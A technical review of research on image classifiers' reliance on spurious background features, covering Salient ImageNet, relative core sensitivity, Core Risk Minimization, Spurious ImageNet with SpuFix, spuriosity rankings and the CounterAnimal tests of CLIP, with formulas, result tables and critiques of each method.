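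Let C be core accuracy, S spurious accuracy and a their average. If a stays fixed, the gap can grow only until S reaches 0 or C reaches 1. When a is below 0.5, S reaches 0 first. C is then 2a, and so is the gap. When a is above 0.5, C reaches 1 first, which leaves S at 2a − 1 and the gap at 2(1 − a). The largest possible gap is therefore twice the smaller of a and 1 − a:

relative core sensitivity = (C − S) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a))

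The score runs from −1 to 1, and it is negative if noise outside the object lowers accuracy more than noise on it. For example, Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way and measured a core accuracy of 52.02% and a spurious accuracy of 12.12%. The average of the two is 32.07%, so the largest possible gap is 64.14 points. Dividing the actual gap of 39.90 points by that number gives a score of 0.622. They report 0.624 because they computed the score separately for four training runs and averaged the results.

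### Forty-two networks from 2022

Singla and colleagues used the score to compare 42 pretrained networks, all from 2022 or earlier. The convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and the transformers 0.23. The two lowest scores, 0.12 and 0.14, came from CLIP transformers used zero-shot, meaning they chose the class whose name, placed in a caption, best matched the image. Tests on unaltered photographs give conflicting results for CLIP.

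Some of the difference between the two families comes from the formula. These five networks show how:

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Fall with noise outside the object | Fall with noise on the object | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 92.2% | 7.8 points | 34.6 points | 0.46 |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 93.6% | 0.5 | 4.4 | 0.22 |
| DeiT-B/16 (transformer) | 95.8% | 1.1 | 4.1 | 0.22 |
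| ViT-T/16 (small transformer) | 61.1% | 24.3 | 49.3 | 0.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 73.1% | 7.7 | 17.3 | 0.12 |

Noise outside the object lowers the accuracy of Swin-S by half a point and that of ViT-T/16 by 24 points, yet ViT-T/16 has the better score. When a is above 0.5, the formula amounts to the difference between the two error rates divided by their sum, and those rates include errors that the network makes without any noise. Most of Swin-S's errors are of this kind. Counting only the errors that noise adds, Swin-S scores 0.81 and ResNet-50 scores 0.63. Most of the convolutional networks would still score better than most of the transformers, and CLIP's transformers would stay near the bottom, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whether errors made without noise are counted.

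The training method matters as well. Among networks that had learned their features without labels by a method called DINO, the two transformers scored 0.33 and 0.34 and the ResNet-50 scored 0.34. Singla and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that heavy alteration of training images, which many transformers need, may damage core regions and lead networks to rely more on the background.

They also report that adversarial training, the procedure that produces robust models, lowered the average score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. Their full results show that only the stronger version, which allows pixel changes of total size up to 3, lowered the score. ResNets trained that way averaged 0.31, while those trained with the weaker version, which allows changes up to 1, averaged 0.45. The robust model used to make Salient ImageNet's masks was trained with the stronger version.

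Other work has not settled whether transformers rely more on spurious features. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) found that transformers relied less on them on three benchmarks when trained on a large enough data set. They measured how well networks classify examples that break the correlation, which is closer to the practical concern than adding noise is. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), which used real photographs of cues without the object, describes spurious features as mainly a problem of the training set rather than the classifier.

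Differences in how well networks tolerate noise also confound the measurement. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) tested 1,174 pretrained networks with noise over the whole image and found that those with large convolution filters and small input images were more accurate under noise than their accuracy on clean images would predict. Neither property has much to do with whether a network relies on the background, such as the water behind a duck. Relative core sensitivity corrects for a network's average tolerance of noise, but not for tolerating noise better in some kinds of region than in others.

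A newer study, *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026), handles the side effects of editing more carefully. Li pasted objects onto new backgrounds, using 20 ImageNet classifiers to choose hard backgrounds and another 20 to test them on new photographs. As a control, Li also pasted each object back onto its own photograph and excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than eight. On the new photographs, six of the 20 test classifiers failed this check. The other 14 averaged 50.3% accuracy with random backgrounds and 43.7% with the hard ones. Background therefore still matters to a wide range of classifiers, although two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, accounted for most of the drop. Li doesn't rank transformers against convolutional networks.

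### Hand-drawn masks

The masks in Salient ImageNet come from a network, so they may miss part of the object. Moayeri and colleagues avoided this in RIVAL10, a set of 26,484 ImageNet images for which Mechanical Turk workers outlined the objects by hand. RIVAL10 has ten broad classes, each made from two ImageNet classes (the deer class, for instance, combines gazelles and impalas). Workers also marked and outlined 18 attributes, such as beaks and wheels. To check quality, the researchers mixed in images they had already outlined. The average overlap between the workers' outlines and the researchers' was 0.745, where 1 would be a perfect match.

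Moayeri and colleagues gave each network a new last layer for the ten classes and tested it on about 5,300 images at seven noise levels, with ten random draws per level. Robust ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity, well below standard ones. A test without noise agreed with this result. When the researchers turned the background plain grey, robust ResNets were among the networks that lost the most accuracy. Transformers sometimes scored below ResNets at low noise levels, but their score rose as the noise got stronger, while the ResNets' score stayed about the same. Results at the single level of 0.25 used in the 42-network comparison therefore can't represent transformers in general.

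Sensitivity to noise often depended on the class too. Many networks were more sensitive to noise around ships than to noise on them, and heat maps suggested that these networks relied on water and coasts.

Salient ImageNet has no core masks for 15 classes because workers voted all five units for each spurious. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi had workers outline the objects in these classes, which include "ski", "snorkel", "howler monkey" and "space bar". The dataset has 19,097 training images and 750 test images. Five workers outlined every test image, and a pixel counts as part of the object if most of them included it.

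On these images, relative foreground sensitivity was often negative, meaning that noise in the background did more harm than noise on the object. The researchers also removed the object in three ways. They greyed out its pixels, greyed out the rectangle around it, or covered that rectangle with a neighbouring piece of the image. A DeiT transformer, choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, still gave the original class more than half the time under each method. The first method leaves the object's outline visible, but the other two do not. The original class may still be the best guess for a picture of a snowy slope with a skier and no skis, but the result shows how little these networks rely on the object.

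Objects in Hard ImageNet are smaller and further from the centre than those in RIVAL10, and the usual cropping sometimes cuts them out entirely. A follow-up, *Corner Cases* (2025), reports the same relationship in its own variant of ImageNet, where the size and position of the core features are negatively correlated with the strength of spurious cues in the background.

### Core Risk Minimization

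Masks can also guide training. Singla and colleagues propose an objective that they call Core Risk Minimization. It replaces each training image with a version that has noise outside the core region:

minimise over θ: the average of ℓ(θ; x + z ⊙ (1 − c), y)

Here c is the core mask without enlargement, and the average is over the training images and random draws of the noise z. If c is 1 everywhere, the noise disappears and the formula becomes standard training.

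They tried two ways of approximating this. The simpler one draws noise once for each image and adds it outside the core region. Networks trained on noisy images alone became less accurate on clean ones, so the researchers left a random half or so of the batches clean. The other way, saliency regularisation, adds no noise. It computes how strongly the loss would react to a tiny change in each pixel and adds a penalty for reactions outside the core region:

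penalty = ‖(1 − c) ⊙ ∇ₓℓ(θ; x, y)‖²

Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓℓ measures how much the loss changes when one pixel value changes slightly. A network with a low penalty hardly responds to small changes in the background, at least near the images it trained on.

Training needs many masks, and Singla, Moayeri and Feizi's project website, *Salient Imagenet Dataset*, lists 6,405,835, exactly five for every image in ImageNet's training set. Workers' checks cover only a fraction of these, including about 1.1 million core masks. In training, Singla and colleagues used the heat maps of all core units of a class, even for images in which a unit barely responds, so some of these masks probably mark the wrong place.

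They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch four times with each method and reported averages, with the spread between runs:

| Training | Accuracy without noise | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.37% | 52.02% ± 1.95 | 12.12% ± 1.75 | 0.624 |
| Noise outside the core region | 73.74% | 59.23% ± 6.36 | 11.49% ± 5.67 | 0.692 |
| Saliency regularisation | 75.06% | 54.37% ± 1.66 | 12.37% ± 2.39 | 0.633 |
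| Both | 74.95% | 63.86% ± 2.92 | 8.97% ± 2.95 | 0.759 |

The combination raised core accuracy by almost 12 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. The gain from noise alone is much less certain, since the runs differed by nearly as much as the gain. Scores in this table should not be compared with those of the 42 pretrained networks. The standard network here scored 0.624, higher than all 42, the best of which reached 0.57. It trained for only 15 passes through the data and without the usual random alterations of the images, which is unlikely to have made it the least dependent on backgrounds. The pretrained networks also had an advantage, because the test images come from ImageNet's training set and most of them had already trained on those images.

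### Does the network stop using the cue?

Core Risk Minimization trains a network on images with noise added outside the object, and core accuracy measures how well the network classifies such images. A network could therefore score well by learning to tolerate the noise, while still using water to recognise ducks in images without noise.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can happen in a simple linear model. Suppose that D background pixels each equal the label exactly, and that one object feature equals the label plus a random error with variance 1/K. Training with noise on the background gives the object feature a weight of K/(D + K) and the background pixels a combined weight of D/(D + K). With K = 10, ten background pixels share half of the weight, and 990 share 99% of it. The cue survives because the noise in each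 pixel is independent and mostly cancels out when the model averages many pixels, and water behind a duck can fill tens of thousands of them.

Their experiments with real images gave mixed results. In one data set, half of the pictures of harmless skin lesions contain a coloured patch, and networks learn to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Adding noise to the patch during training gave a worst-group accuracy of 55.2%, compared with 55.9% for standard training. In pictures of healthy and diseased leaves, adding noise to the background raised worst-group accuracy from 54.8% to 64.5%. The test replaced the background with a uniform colour, so the gain was not just tolerance of noise. Heo and colleagues think the cues in those backgrounds were so fragile that a little noise destroyed them.

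Searching for the most harmful change to the masked region worked better than drawing the change at random. It raised worst-group accuracy to 64.4% on skin and 78.5% on leaves. Adding a penalty similar to saliency regularisation raised worst-group accuracy on skin to 67.5%. Heo and colleagues did not test random noise with such a penalty, the combination that did best for Singla and colleagues.

Hard ImageNet lets one check reliance more directly, by removing the object and seeing whether the network still names it. Moayeri and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on the dataset's 15 classes with Core Risk Minimization. They also tried Kirichenko and colleagues' method of retraining on balanced data, using the 100 images with the strongest spurious cues and the 100 with the weakest from each class.

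| Last layer of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on intact images | Accuracy with the object greyed out (lower is better) | Relative foreground sensitivity, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.25% | 75.94% | −0.18 |
| Core Risk Minimization | 92.91% | 76.20% | −0.08 |
| Balanced data | 94.39% | 73.53% | −0.27 |
| Both | 91.31% | 72.59% | −0.23 |

Core Risk Minimization improved ResNet-50's noise score, but the network predicted the missing object as often as before. With balanced data, it predicted the missing object a little less often, but its noise score got worse. For a DeiT transformer, Core Risk Minimization improved both measures, lowering accuracy without the object from 84.22% to 81.02%. All these changes are small. Retraining the last layer cannot change what the units respond to, so training the whole network might do more. The ResNet-50 results show that the noise score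 can improve while the network uses the background as much as before, so the rise in core accuracy to 63.86% is weak evidence that the network relies less on natural cues.

### The matchstick

Reducing reliance on a spurious feature, such as a matchstick's flame, may not always be an improvement. In one picture from Singla and colleagues, most of the stick lies outside the frame, but the robust ResNet-50 still classifies it correctly because of the flame. In another picture, though, the same network mistakes a fireboat for an airship, apparently because something in it looks like a cloudy sky.

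To see which case is more common, they compared the images that the network correctly assigned to each class with those it wrongly assigned to it. This analysis uses the values of the core and spurious units rather than noise, and covers the 324 classes that have both. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had higher spurious values and lower core values, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. The reverse was true in 17 classes, where the spurious features seem to have helped. The remaining 223 classes fit neither pattern.

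Core Risk Minimization is meant to handle images where the matchstick is out of view, because it adds no noise when an image has no core mask. In the experiments, however, every image of a class with core units gets a mask, whether or not the object is in view. Rescaling gives every heat map a brightest spot, so if the stick is out of the frame, the mask will probably mark something else, and the training noise may cover the flame. The test has the same problem, since a network that recognises the match by its flame loses core accuracy when noise covers the flame, even though using the flame was sensible.

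## Testing classifiers on unaltered photographs

Researchers can avoid the side effects of added noise by testing classifiers on real photographs in which an object or its usual cue appears without the other. For *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Yannic Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs of a cue without the object, such as a bird feeder with no hummingbird. For *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) looked for photographs of an object without its cue, such as an otter on land.

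### Cues that trigger a class by themselves

A classifier that associates bird feeders with hummingbirds may only become more confident about birds it would have recognised anyway. Neuhaus and colleagues look for harmful spurious features, which make a classifier predict a class even when the object is absent. They describe two ways this causes errors.

Sometimes a classifier assigns a class to an object that belongs to none of its classes, such as labeling an empty feeder "hummingbird". Feeders appear in ImageNet's training set only with hummingbirds, and accuracy on the test set doesn't reveal the fault, so it may go unnoticed until someone uses the classifier. In other cases, two classes share the cue. Jets of water appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, and classifiers then mistake fountains for fireboats. Feeders cause both kinds of error, because classifiers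 also label bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

### Neural PCA

To find such cues, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a robust ResNet-50, as Singla and Feizi did, but they look at combinations of units instead of single ones. For an image x and a class i, let c(x) be the list of the 2,048 contributions w(i,j)·r(j) that the units make to the class score. Let c̄ be the average of these lists over the training images of the class. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the lists vary most from image to image. The first direction, v(1), captures as much of the variation as any single direction can. The second captures as much as possible of what remains while staying at right angles to v(1), and so on. The contribution of component l to the class score is:

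α(l) = (sum of the entries of v(l)) · ⟨c(x) − c̄, v(l)⟩

The angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The class score then splits into:

score(i) = α(1) + α(2) + … + α(2048) + the average score of class i on its own training images

Suppose there were only two units, and an image raised their contributions 3 and 4 above the average. If v(1) is (0.6, 0.8), the bracket is 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5. The entries of v(1) add up to 1.4, so α(1) is 1.4·5 = 7, which is the whole rise in the score. The second direction, (0.8, −0.6), contributes nothing for this image because 0.8·3 − 0.6·4 = 0.

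If a cue appears in only some images of a class, the contributions of the units that encode it rise and fall together across the class. PCA can capture this shared variation as one component, even if the cue is spread over many units that each contribute little.

For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components that varied most and generated an image for each. Starting from plain grey, they changed the pixels in 200 steps to raise α(l), limiting the total change to 30. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. This favours harmful cues, because a generated picture of a feeder with no bird gets high confidence only if the feeder alone is enough for the network to predict the bird.

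A machine-learning researcher then looked at the generated image, the five training images with the highest α(l), and heat maps for all six. A component counted as spurious if it met three conditions:

- the generated image mainly showed something that isn't part of the class object
- the five training images consistently showed the same thing
- the heat maps were mostly off the class object

One researcher spent about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet, and identified 337 spurious components. A second person checked these and removed the doubtful ones, leaving 322 in 230 classes. This check could remove false alarms, but it couldn't recover cues that the first researcher had missed.

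### From the bird feeder to a test image

For "hummingbird", the second component responds to feeders. A feeder is visible in about 15% of the training images, and another 15% show part of one. In five random training images, this component changed the class score by between −1.0 and +2.2. In the generated image, which shows a feeder and no bird, it added 9.7, and the network classified the image as a hummingbird with almost 100% confidence.

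Neuhaus and colleagues then sorted the nine million photographs of OpenImages, a public collection, by the value of this component. From the top 625 that the robust network classified as hummingbirds, they kept the 77 that contained no hummingbird and that three ordinary networks also classified as hummingbirds. The same search for graffiti, a cue for "freight car", left 179 photographs. The robust network's confidence ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 in the ten hummingbird examples that the paper shows.

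Many of the 77 photographs show red flowers instead of feeders. Hummingbird feeders often have parts that imitate flowers. OpenImages has few pictures of feeders, so Neuhaus and colleagues also took some from Flickr. The finished test set, Spurious ImageNet, draws on OpenImages, and its sample pictures for this class are labeled "red flowers". A network's score for "hummingbird" may therefore depend more on how it classifies pictures of flowers than on how it classifies pictures of feeders.

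Spurious ImageNet covers 100 of the 322 features, with 75 photographs for each. Two people had to agree that a photograph showed the feature but not the class object. Only two of the four networks had to predict the class, a looser condition than in the first search.

### Scores by training set

The score is an AUC, the measure Zech and colleagues used for their pneumonia detector. Here, it is the chance that the network gives the class a higher probability on a random ImageNet test image of that class than on a random photograph of the cue alone. Neuhaus and colleagues average it over the 100 classes.

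| Network | Training data | Mean AUC | Mean AUC after SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 (used to find the cues) | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| Robust ResNet-50 of Singla and Feizi | ImageNet | 0.651 | 0.764 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 (transformer) | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
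| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | 0.943 | 0.943 |
| ViT-L/14, based on CLIP | LAION-2B | 0.912 | 0.914 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. Some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, are classes in it, so a network trained on it can label an empty feeder "bird feeder" instead of "hummingbird". Much of the benefit remains after further training on the usual 1,000 classes. Networks trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web, had similar scores but no better.

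Neuhaus and colleagues blame the training set more than the classifier. The first two ConvNeXt-L rows support this, since the larger training set raised the score by 0.107 with the same design. But the three ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet range from 0.803 to 0.882, so the design and the training procedure matter too. The scores are also averages, and more data hardly helped some classes, such as "flagpole", where the cue is an American flag, and "bookshop", where it is a storefront.

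A high AUC doesn't prove that the cue has become harmless, because AUC compares probabilities and doesn't depend on which class the network chose. Suppose a network gives "hummingbird" a probability of 0.95 for every hummingbird and 0.80 for every red flower. Its AUC would be a perfect 1, but it would classify every red flower as a hummingbird.

### Photographs that had already fooled two networks

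Neuhaus and colleagues included a photograph in Spurious ImageNet only if it had led at least two of four networks to name an object that wasn't there. The scores therefore measure how far other networks share the mistakes of those four, and can't be used to estimate how often a picture of red flowers is mistaken for a hummingbird.

The four were the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B, all convolutional. A transformer that makes just as many mistakes, but on different photographs, would score better. This may partly explain why ViT-B beat ConvNeXt-L by 0.850 to 0.803 when both had trained only on ImageNet, even though ConvNeXt-L was more accurate on ordinary test images (84.8% against 81.1%). Networks trained on other data have the same advantage, since they may have learned cues that a search based on an ImageNet network doesn't find.

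The robust ResNet-50 was at the greatest disadvantage, because it was used to rank the candidate photographs as well as to vote on them. However, Singla and Feizi's robust network was not used in the selection and scored almost as low (0.651, against 0.630 for the ResNet-50). Unless the two robust networks make nearly the same mistakes, the selection explains little of the ResNet-50's low score. Choosing the photographs with some networks and testing others, as Li did with backgrounds, would have settled whether it did.

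### Subtracting the cue from the score

Because the class score is a sum of components, one can remove the spurious ones without retraining the network. Neuhaus and colleagues call this correction SpuFix:

corrected score(i) = score(i) − Σ max(α(l), 0), summed over the spurious components l of class i

The correction removes only positive contributions, so a feeder can no longer raise the score for "hummingbird". In a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder, it removes the feeder's positive contribution but keeps the bird's.

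On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues regard some of the lost accuracy as an improvement, because cropping often removes the object from test images for "puck" and "balance beam", and the network had been classifying those images correctly from the surroundings.

The components belong to one network, so applying the correction to another requires an extra step. For each training image of the class, SpuFix subtracts the class average from the second network's list of contributions and multiplies the result by the robust network's α(l) for that image. Summing these results over the class and scaling the sum to length 1 gives a direction in the second network. Images with a prominent feeder have a large α(l), so the direction points towards whatever changes in the second network when a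 feeder appears. SpuFix then removes positive contributions along that direction.

The large gain on the robust ResNet-50 is partly a result of how Neuhaus and colleagues chose the test photographs. They picked ones with high values of α(l), the same number that the correction subtracts. The gain on Singla and Feizi's robust network, from 0.651 to 0.764, is better evidence because it required the extra step. For ordinary networks the gains were much smaller, at most 0.025 and usually below 0.01. SpuFix barely reduces accuracy on these networks, but it leaves most of the problem uncorrected.

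### What single units miss

Neuhaus and colleagues also criticise labelling single units. Singla and Feizi ranked units by their average contribution to a class. For "hummingbird", the five highest-ranked units all respond to similar images, and none reveals the feeder. A cue in 15% of the images changes the average little but accounts for much of the variation, and PCA finds the directions of greatest variation. Because these directions are at right angles to each other, they also tend to pick out different groups of images. Singla and Feizi's units also missed the graffiti on freight cars and the eucalyptus around koalas.

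Singla and Feizi's approach found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, and neural PCA found 322 in 230, but these counts don't show which method finds more because the studies differed. Neuhaus and colleagues wanted only harmful cues, set stricter conditions, used a different network, and looked at ten components per class instead of five units. When they ran neural PCA on Singla and Feizi's network with five components per class and the looser conditions, they found more spurious features than Singla and Feizi had.

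A single component can still respond to more than one feature. The search for bird feeders returned so many red flowers because the same component responds to both. The labels also rest on the judgement of two people, whereas Singla and Feizi had five votes for every unit.

### Sorting a class by its cues

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues use the 630 spurious features that crowd workers had labelled, but without adding noise or looking for new images. They give each image of a class a spuriosity score, which is high when the image strongly shows the known spurious features of that class:

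spuriosity(x) = the average, over the spurious units j of the class, of (r(j) − μ(j)) / σ(j)

Here r(j) is the value of unit j in the robust ResNet-50, and μ(j) and σ(j) are its mean and standard deviation over the images of the class. Dividing by σ(j) stops a unit with large values from dominating the average. If an otter image is two standard deviations above the mean on one unit and half a standard deviation below it on another, its spuriosity is (2 − 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The ranking for "otter" runs from animals in rippling water at the top to otters on land at the bottom.

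A network's spurious gap on a class is its accuracy on the ten validation images with the highest spuriosity minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, including Singla and Feizi, prefer the gap to their earlier noise test partly because it uses only ordinary photographs. They also say the noise results depended too much on the strength of the noise.

The method needs a robust network, but not a new one for every data set. On three smaller data sets, the researchers kept the ImageNet-trained network and fitted only a new last layer for each task. For Waterbirds, this recovered the land and water backgrounds. For hair colour in CelebA, it found a unit that responds to faces. The images ranked highest for that unit showed people of one skin colour, and those ranked lowest showed people of another. Comparing both ends of the ranking revealed this difference,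 which a heat map alone couldn't have shown.

### Gaps in 89 networks

All 89 networks that Wang, Moayeri and colleagues tested did worse on the low-spuriosity images, by 10 to 30 percentage points on average over the 357 classes. The variance of the gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between networks. Across classes, the gaps of two networks had an average correlation of 0.69, so one network's gaps predict about half of the variation in another's. The researchers conclude that reliance on spurious features depends far more on what data a network was trained on than on how it was trained.

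The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Every network was tested on the same 20 images of each class, and a single image changes the accuracy on its set of ten by 10 points. If the low-spuriosity images of a class include two blurred or mislabelled ones, the gap will be large for every network, and the gaps will be correlated whether or not the networks share a cue. Small samples also make the gaps vary between classes, whereas a network's overall gap is an average over thousands of images. The zero-shot CLIP networks offer some independent support, because they were not trained on ImageNet and their gaps correlated least with those of the other networks.

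The same ranking can supply images for repairing a classifier. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues retrained the last layers of five networks on the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity in each of the 357 classes. Retraining took minutes on one graphics processor, and they stopped as soon as the gap fell below 5 points. The gaps shrank by 10 to 20 points, and overall validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class didn't close the gap. Retraining on images that the network had misclassified narrowed it only slightly and lowered accuracy more, perhaps because many of those images have wrong labels.

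However, the retrained networks were much less accurate on high-spuriosity images than the networks retrained on random images, so part of the gap closed because accuracy fell on those images. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often the cue will appear with the object when the classifier is used.

### Car wheels

In 15.7% of the classes, networks were more accurate when the spurious features were absent. The extreme case is "car wheel", where accuracy was on average 54.2 points lower on the high-spuriosity images. The spurious feature is the body of the car, which is a core feature of ImageNet's car classes. When an image labeled "car wheel" shows a whole car, networks tend to predict a car class instead. This kind of confusion between classes can happen often, because 63.8% of the spurious features that the workers found are core features of another class.

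In many of these cases, the label is at fault. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues checked a corrected set of ImageNet labels that lists every class visible in an image. For the five classes with the most negative gaps, 80% of the images in the top tenth by spuriosity contained objects from more than one class, compared with 8% in the bottom tenth and 14% across ImageNet as a whole. Each class has about 50 validation images, so the percentages for the top and bottom tenths represent roughly 20 of 25 images and 2 of 25.

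Negative gaps can also make an average hide a network's reliance on a cue. A network that relies heavily on a cue in two classes can have an average gap of zero if the cue points to the right label in one class and to a competing label in the other.

### Animals against unusual backgrounds

Tests that use ImageNet's own images can reveal only the cues that occur in ImageNet. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests are therefore unsuitable for CLIP, which learned from captioned web images and may have picked up other cues. They built a data set called CounterAnimal from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of plants and animals.

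To build one test set, researchers downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs for each of a number of ImageNet animal classes, removed poor ones by hand, and labelled the backgrounds with terms such as "snow", "grass" and "sky". They then ran a CLIP transformer, ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, and kept the classes in which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each class, they called the background with the highest accuracy "common" and the one with the lowest "uncommon". The final set has 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs on common backgrounds and 5,926 on uncommon ones. The CLIP model correctly classified 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

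| Network | Training data | Common background | Uncommon background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used for the selection) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's own | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
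| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP networks had smaller drops. Among networks trained on LAION-2B, the drop fell from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest network. Moving from LAION-400M to the much larger LAION-2B hardly helped, but training on DataComp-1B, a more carefully filtered dataset, reduced the drop considerably for ViT-L/14.

Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP to the cues in CounterAnimal. This is clear for networks of the same design, but the ImageNet networks had trained on exactly these classes and were more accurate to begin with. The difference shrinks between networks with similar accuracy on the common backgrounds. The drops for ResNet-50 and the LAION-2B version of ViT-L/14 differ by less than a point, and those for ConvNeXt-L and the DataComp version by less than two. Other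 pairs differ more. For example, an ImageNet ViT-B/16 dropped 10.0 points from 85.0%, while a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on another filtered collection dropped 14.4 points from the same level.

The selection also put CLIP at a disadvantage, as Wang, Lin and colleagues intended. When they repeated it with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of the CLIP network, the CLIP networks were the more robust ones. The two selections often paired the same animal with different backgrounds. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds, but not that it relies on them more than other networks do in general.

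They also tested two early systems that connect a CLIP-style image network to a language model, and had them choose from 20 easily confused classes. Accuracy was only slightly lower on uncommon backgrounds than on common ones, by 8.3 points for MiniGPT4 and 10.0 for LLaVA-1.5, but both systems were right less than half the time even on common backgrounds. LLaVA-1.5's drop was a quarter of its accuracy on common backgrounds, a larger share than OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 lost when choosing from all 1,000 classes.

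Finally, Wang, Lin and colleagues asked whether CLIP's training, which matches each image to its caption, gives any protection. In a simplified linear model, they proved that it doesn't when the background is a strong and nearly perfect predictor of the caption. They then fine-tuned CLIP networks on nine kinds of object, each of which had its own background colour in 80% of the images. When the colours changed, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 was 0.8% after training on captions and 5.3% after training on labels. For a ViT-B/16, it was 21.0% and 1.3%, so captions may have helped that network a little. Before fine-tuning, both networks were about 70% accurate on the changed colours.

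### Is the background to blame?

An animal against an unusual background may be harder to recognise for reasons other than the background itself. A vulture against the sky is probably flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be half hidden by branches. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation network to outline the objects in each photograph, turned everything outside the animal grey, and enlarged the animal to fill the frame.

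If the background caused the whole drop, the drop should have disappeared. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, it shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. It stayed above 5 points for all the CLIP networks of the original study, and remained at about 10 for the DataComp version of ViT-L/14. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the uncommon photographs may simply be harder and that backgrounds are only part of the explanation.

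A weakness of their method is that it requires knowing which outline contains the animal. They chose the outline for which the network gave the correct class the highest probability, so the choice relied on the correct label. This seems to have mattered little, because choosing an outline without the label left a drop of 8.8 points. They also cite AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the outline as extra input, for which the drop shrank only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence, because AlphaCLIP also receives the background and may still use it.

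The same objection applies to spurious gaps, because low-spuriosity images may contain smaller or partly hidden objects, and nobody in these studies removed the backgrounds to check. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), a later benchmark for CLIP, avoids this problem by placing objects from 33 classes against the same list of backgrounds, so that the object stays the same while its surroundings change, but this means the images are altered. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a network's internal representation of an image, still uses all of CounterAnimal's uncommon photographs as a test set.

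### The disagreement over CLIP

*Spuriosity Rankings* contradicts itself on CLIP. The introduction names CLIP as the most biased network and robust networks as the least biased, but in the results, zero-shot CLIP networks did unusually well on low-spuriosity images and robust ResNets did worst. A footnote also describes the CLIP networks as exceptionally robust, and the earlier studies cited in the introduction agree with the results. The two are almost certainly swapped in the introduction.

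However, the results concern effective robustness, not the gap itself. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues fitted a line that predicts a network's accuracy on low-spuriosity images from its accuracy on high-spuriosity ones. Effective robustness is how far the network's actual accuracy on low-spuriosity images lies above that line. For example, if a network has 80% accuracy on high-spuriosity images, and the line predicts 55% on low-spuriosity images but the network reaches 60%, its effective robustness is 5 points and its gap is still 20. The paper shows CLIP's values only in plots, so it supports the claim that CLIP does better on low-spuriosity images than its accuracy on high-spuriosity ones would predict, but not that it has the smallest gap.

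The advantage shrank considerably when the researchers fitted a new last layer to CLIP with ImageNet's training images. This makes sense if zero-shot CLIP does well because it never learned the correlations specific to ImageNet. *From What to How* (2025) also found CLIP more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers, using an AUC test that included 50 of the cues from Spurious ImageNet. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with images that contain writing.

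| Test | Source of the cues | Result for CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on parts of the image | ImageNet network | lowest relative core sensitivity of 42 networks |
| Spurious gaps | ImageNet network | better than its accuracy predicts |
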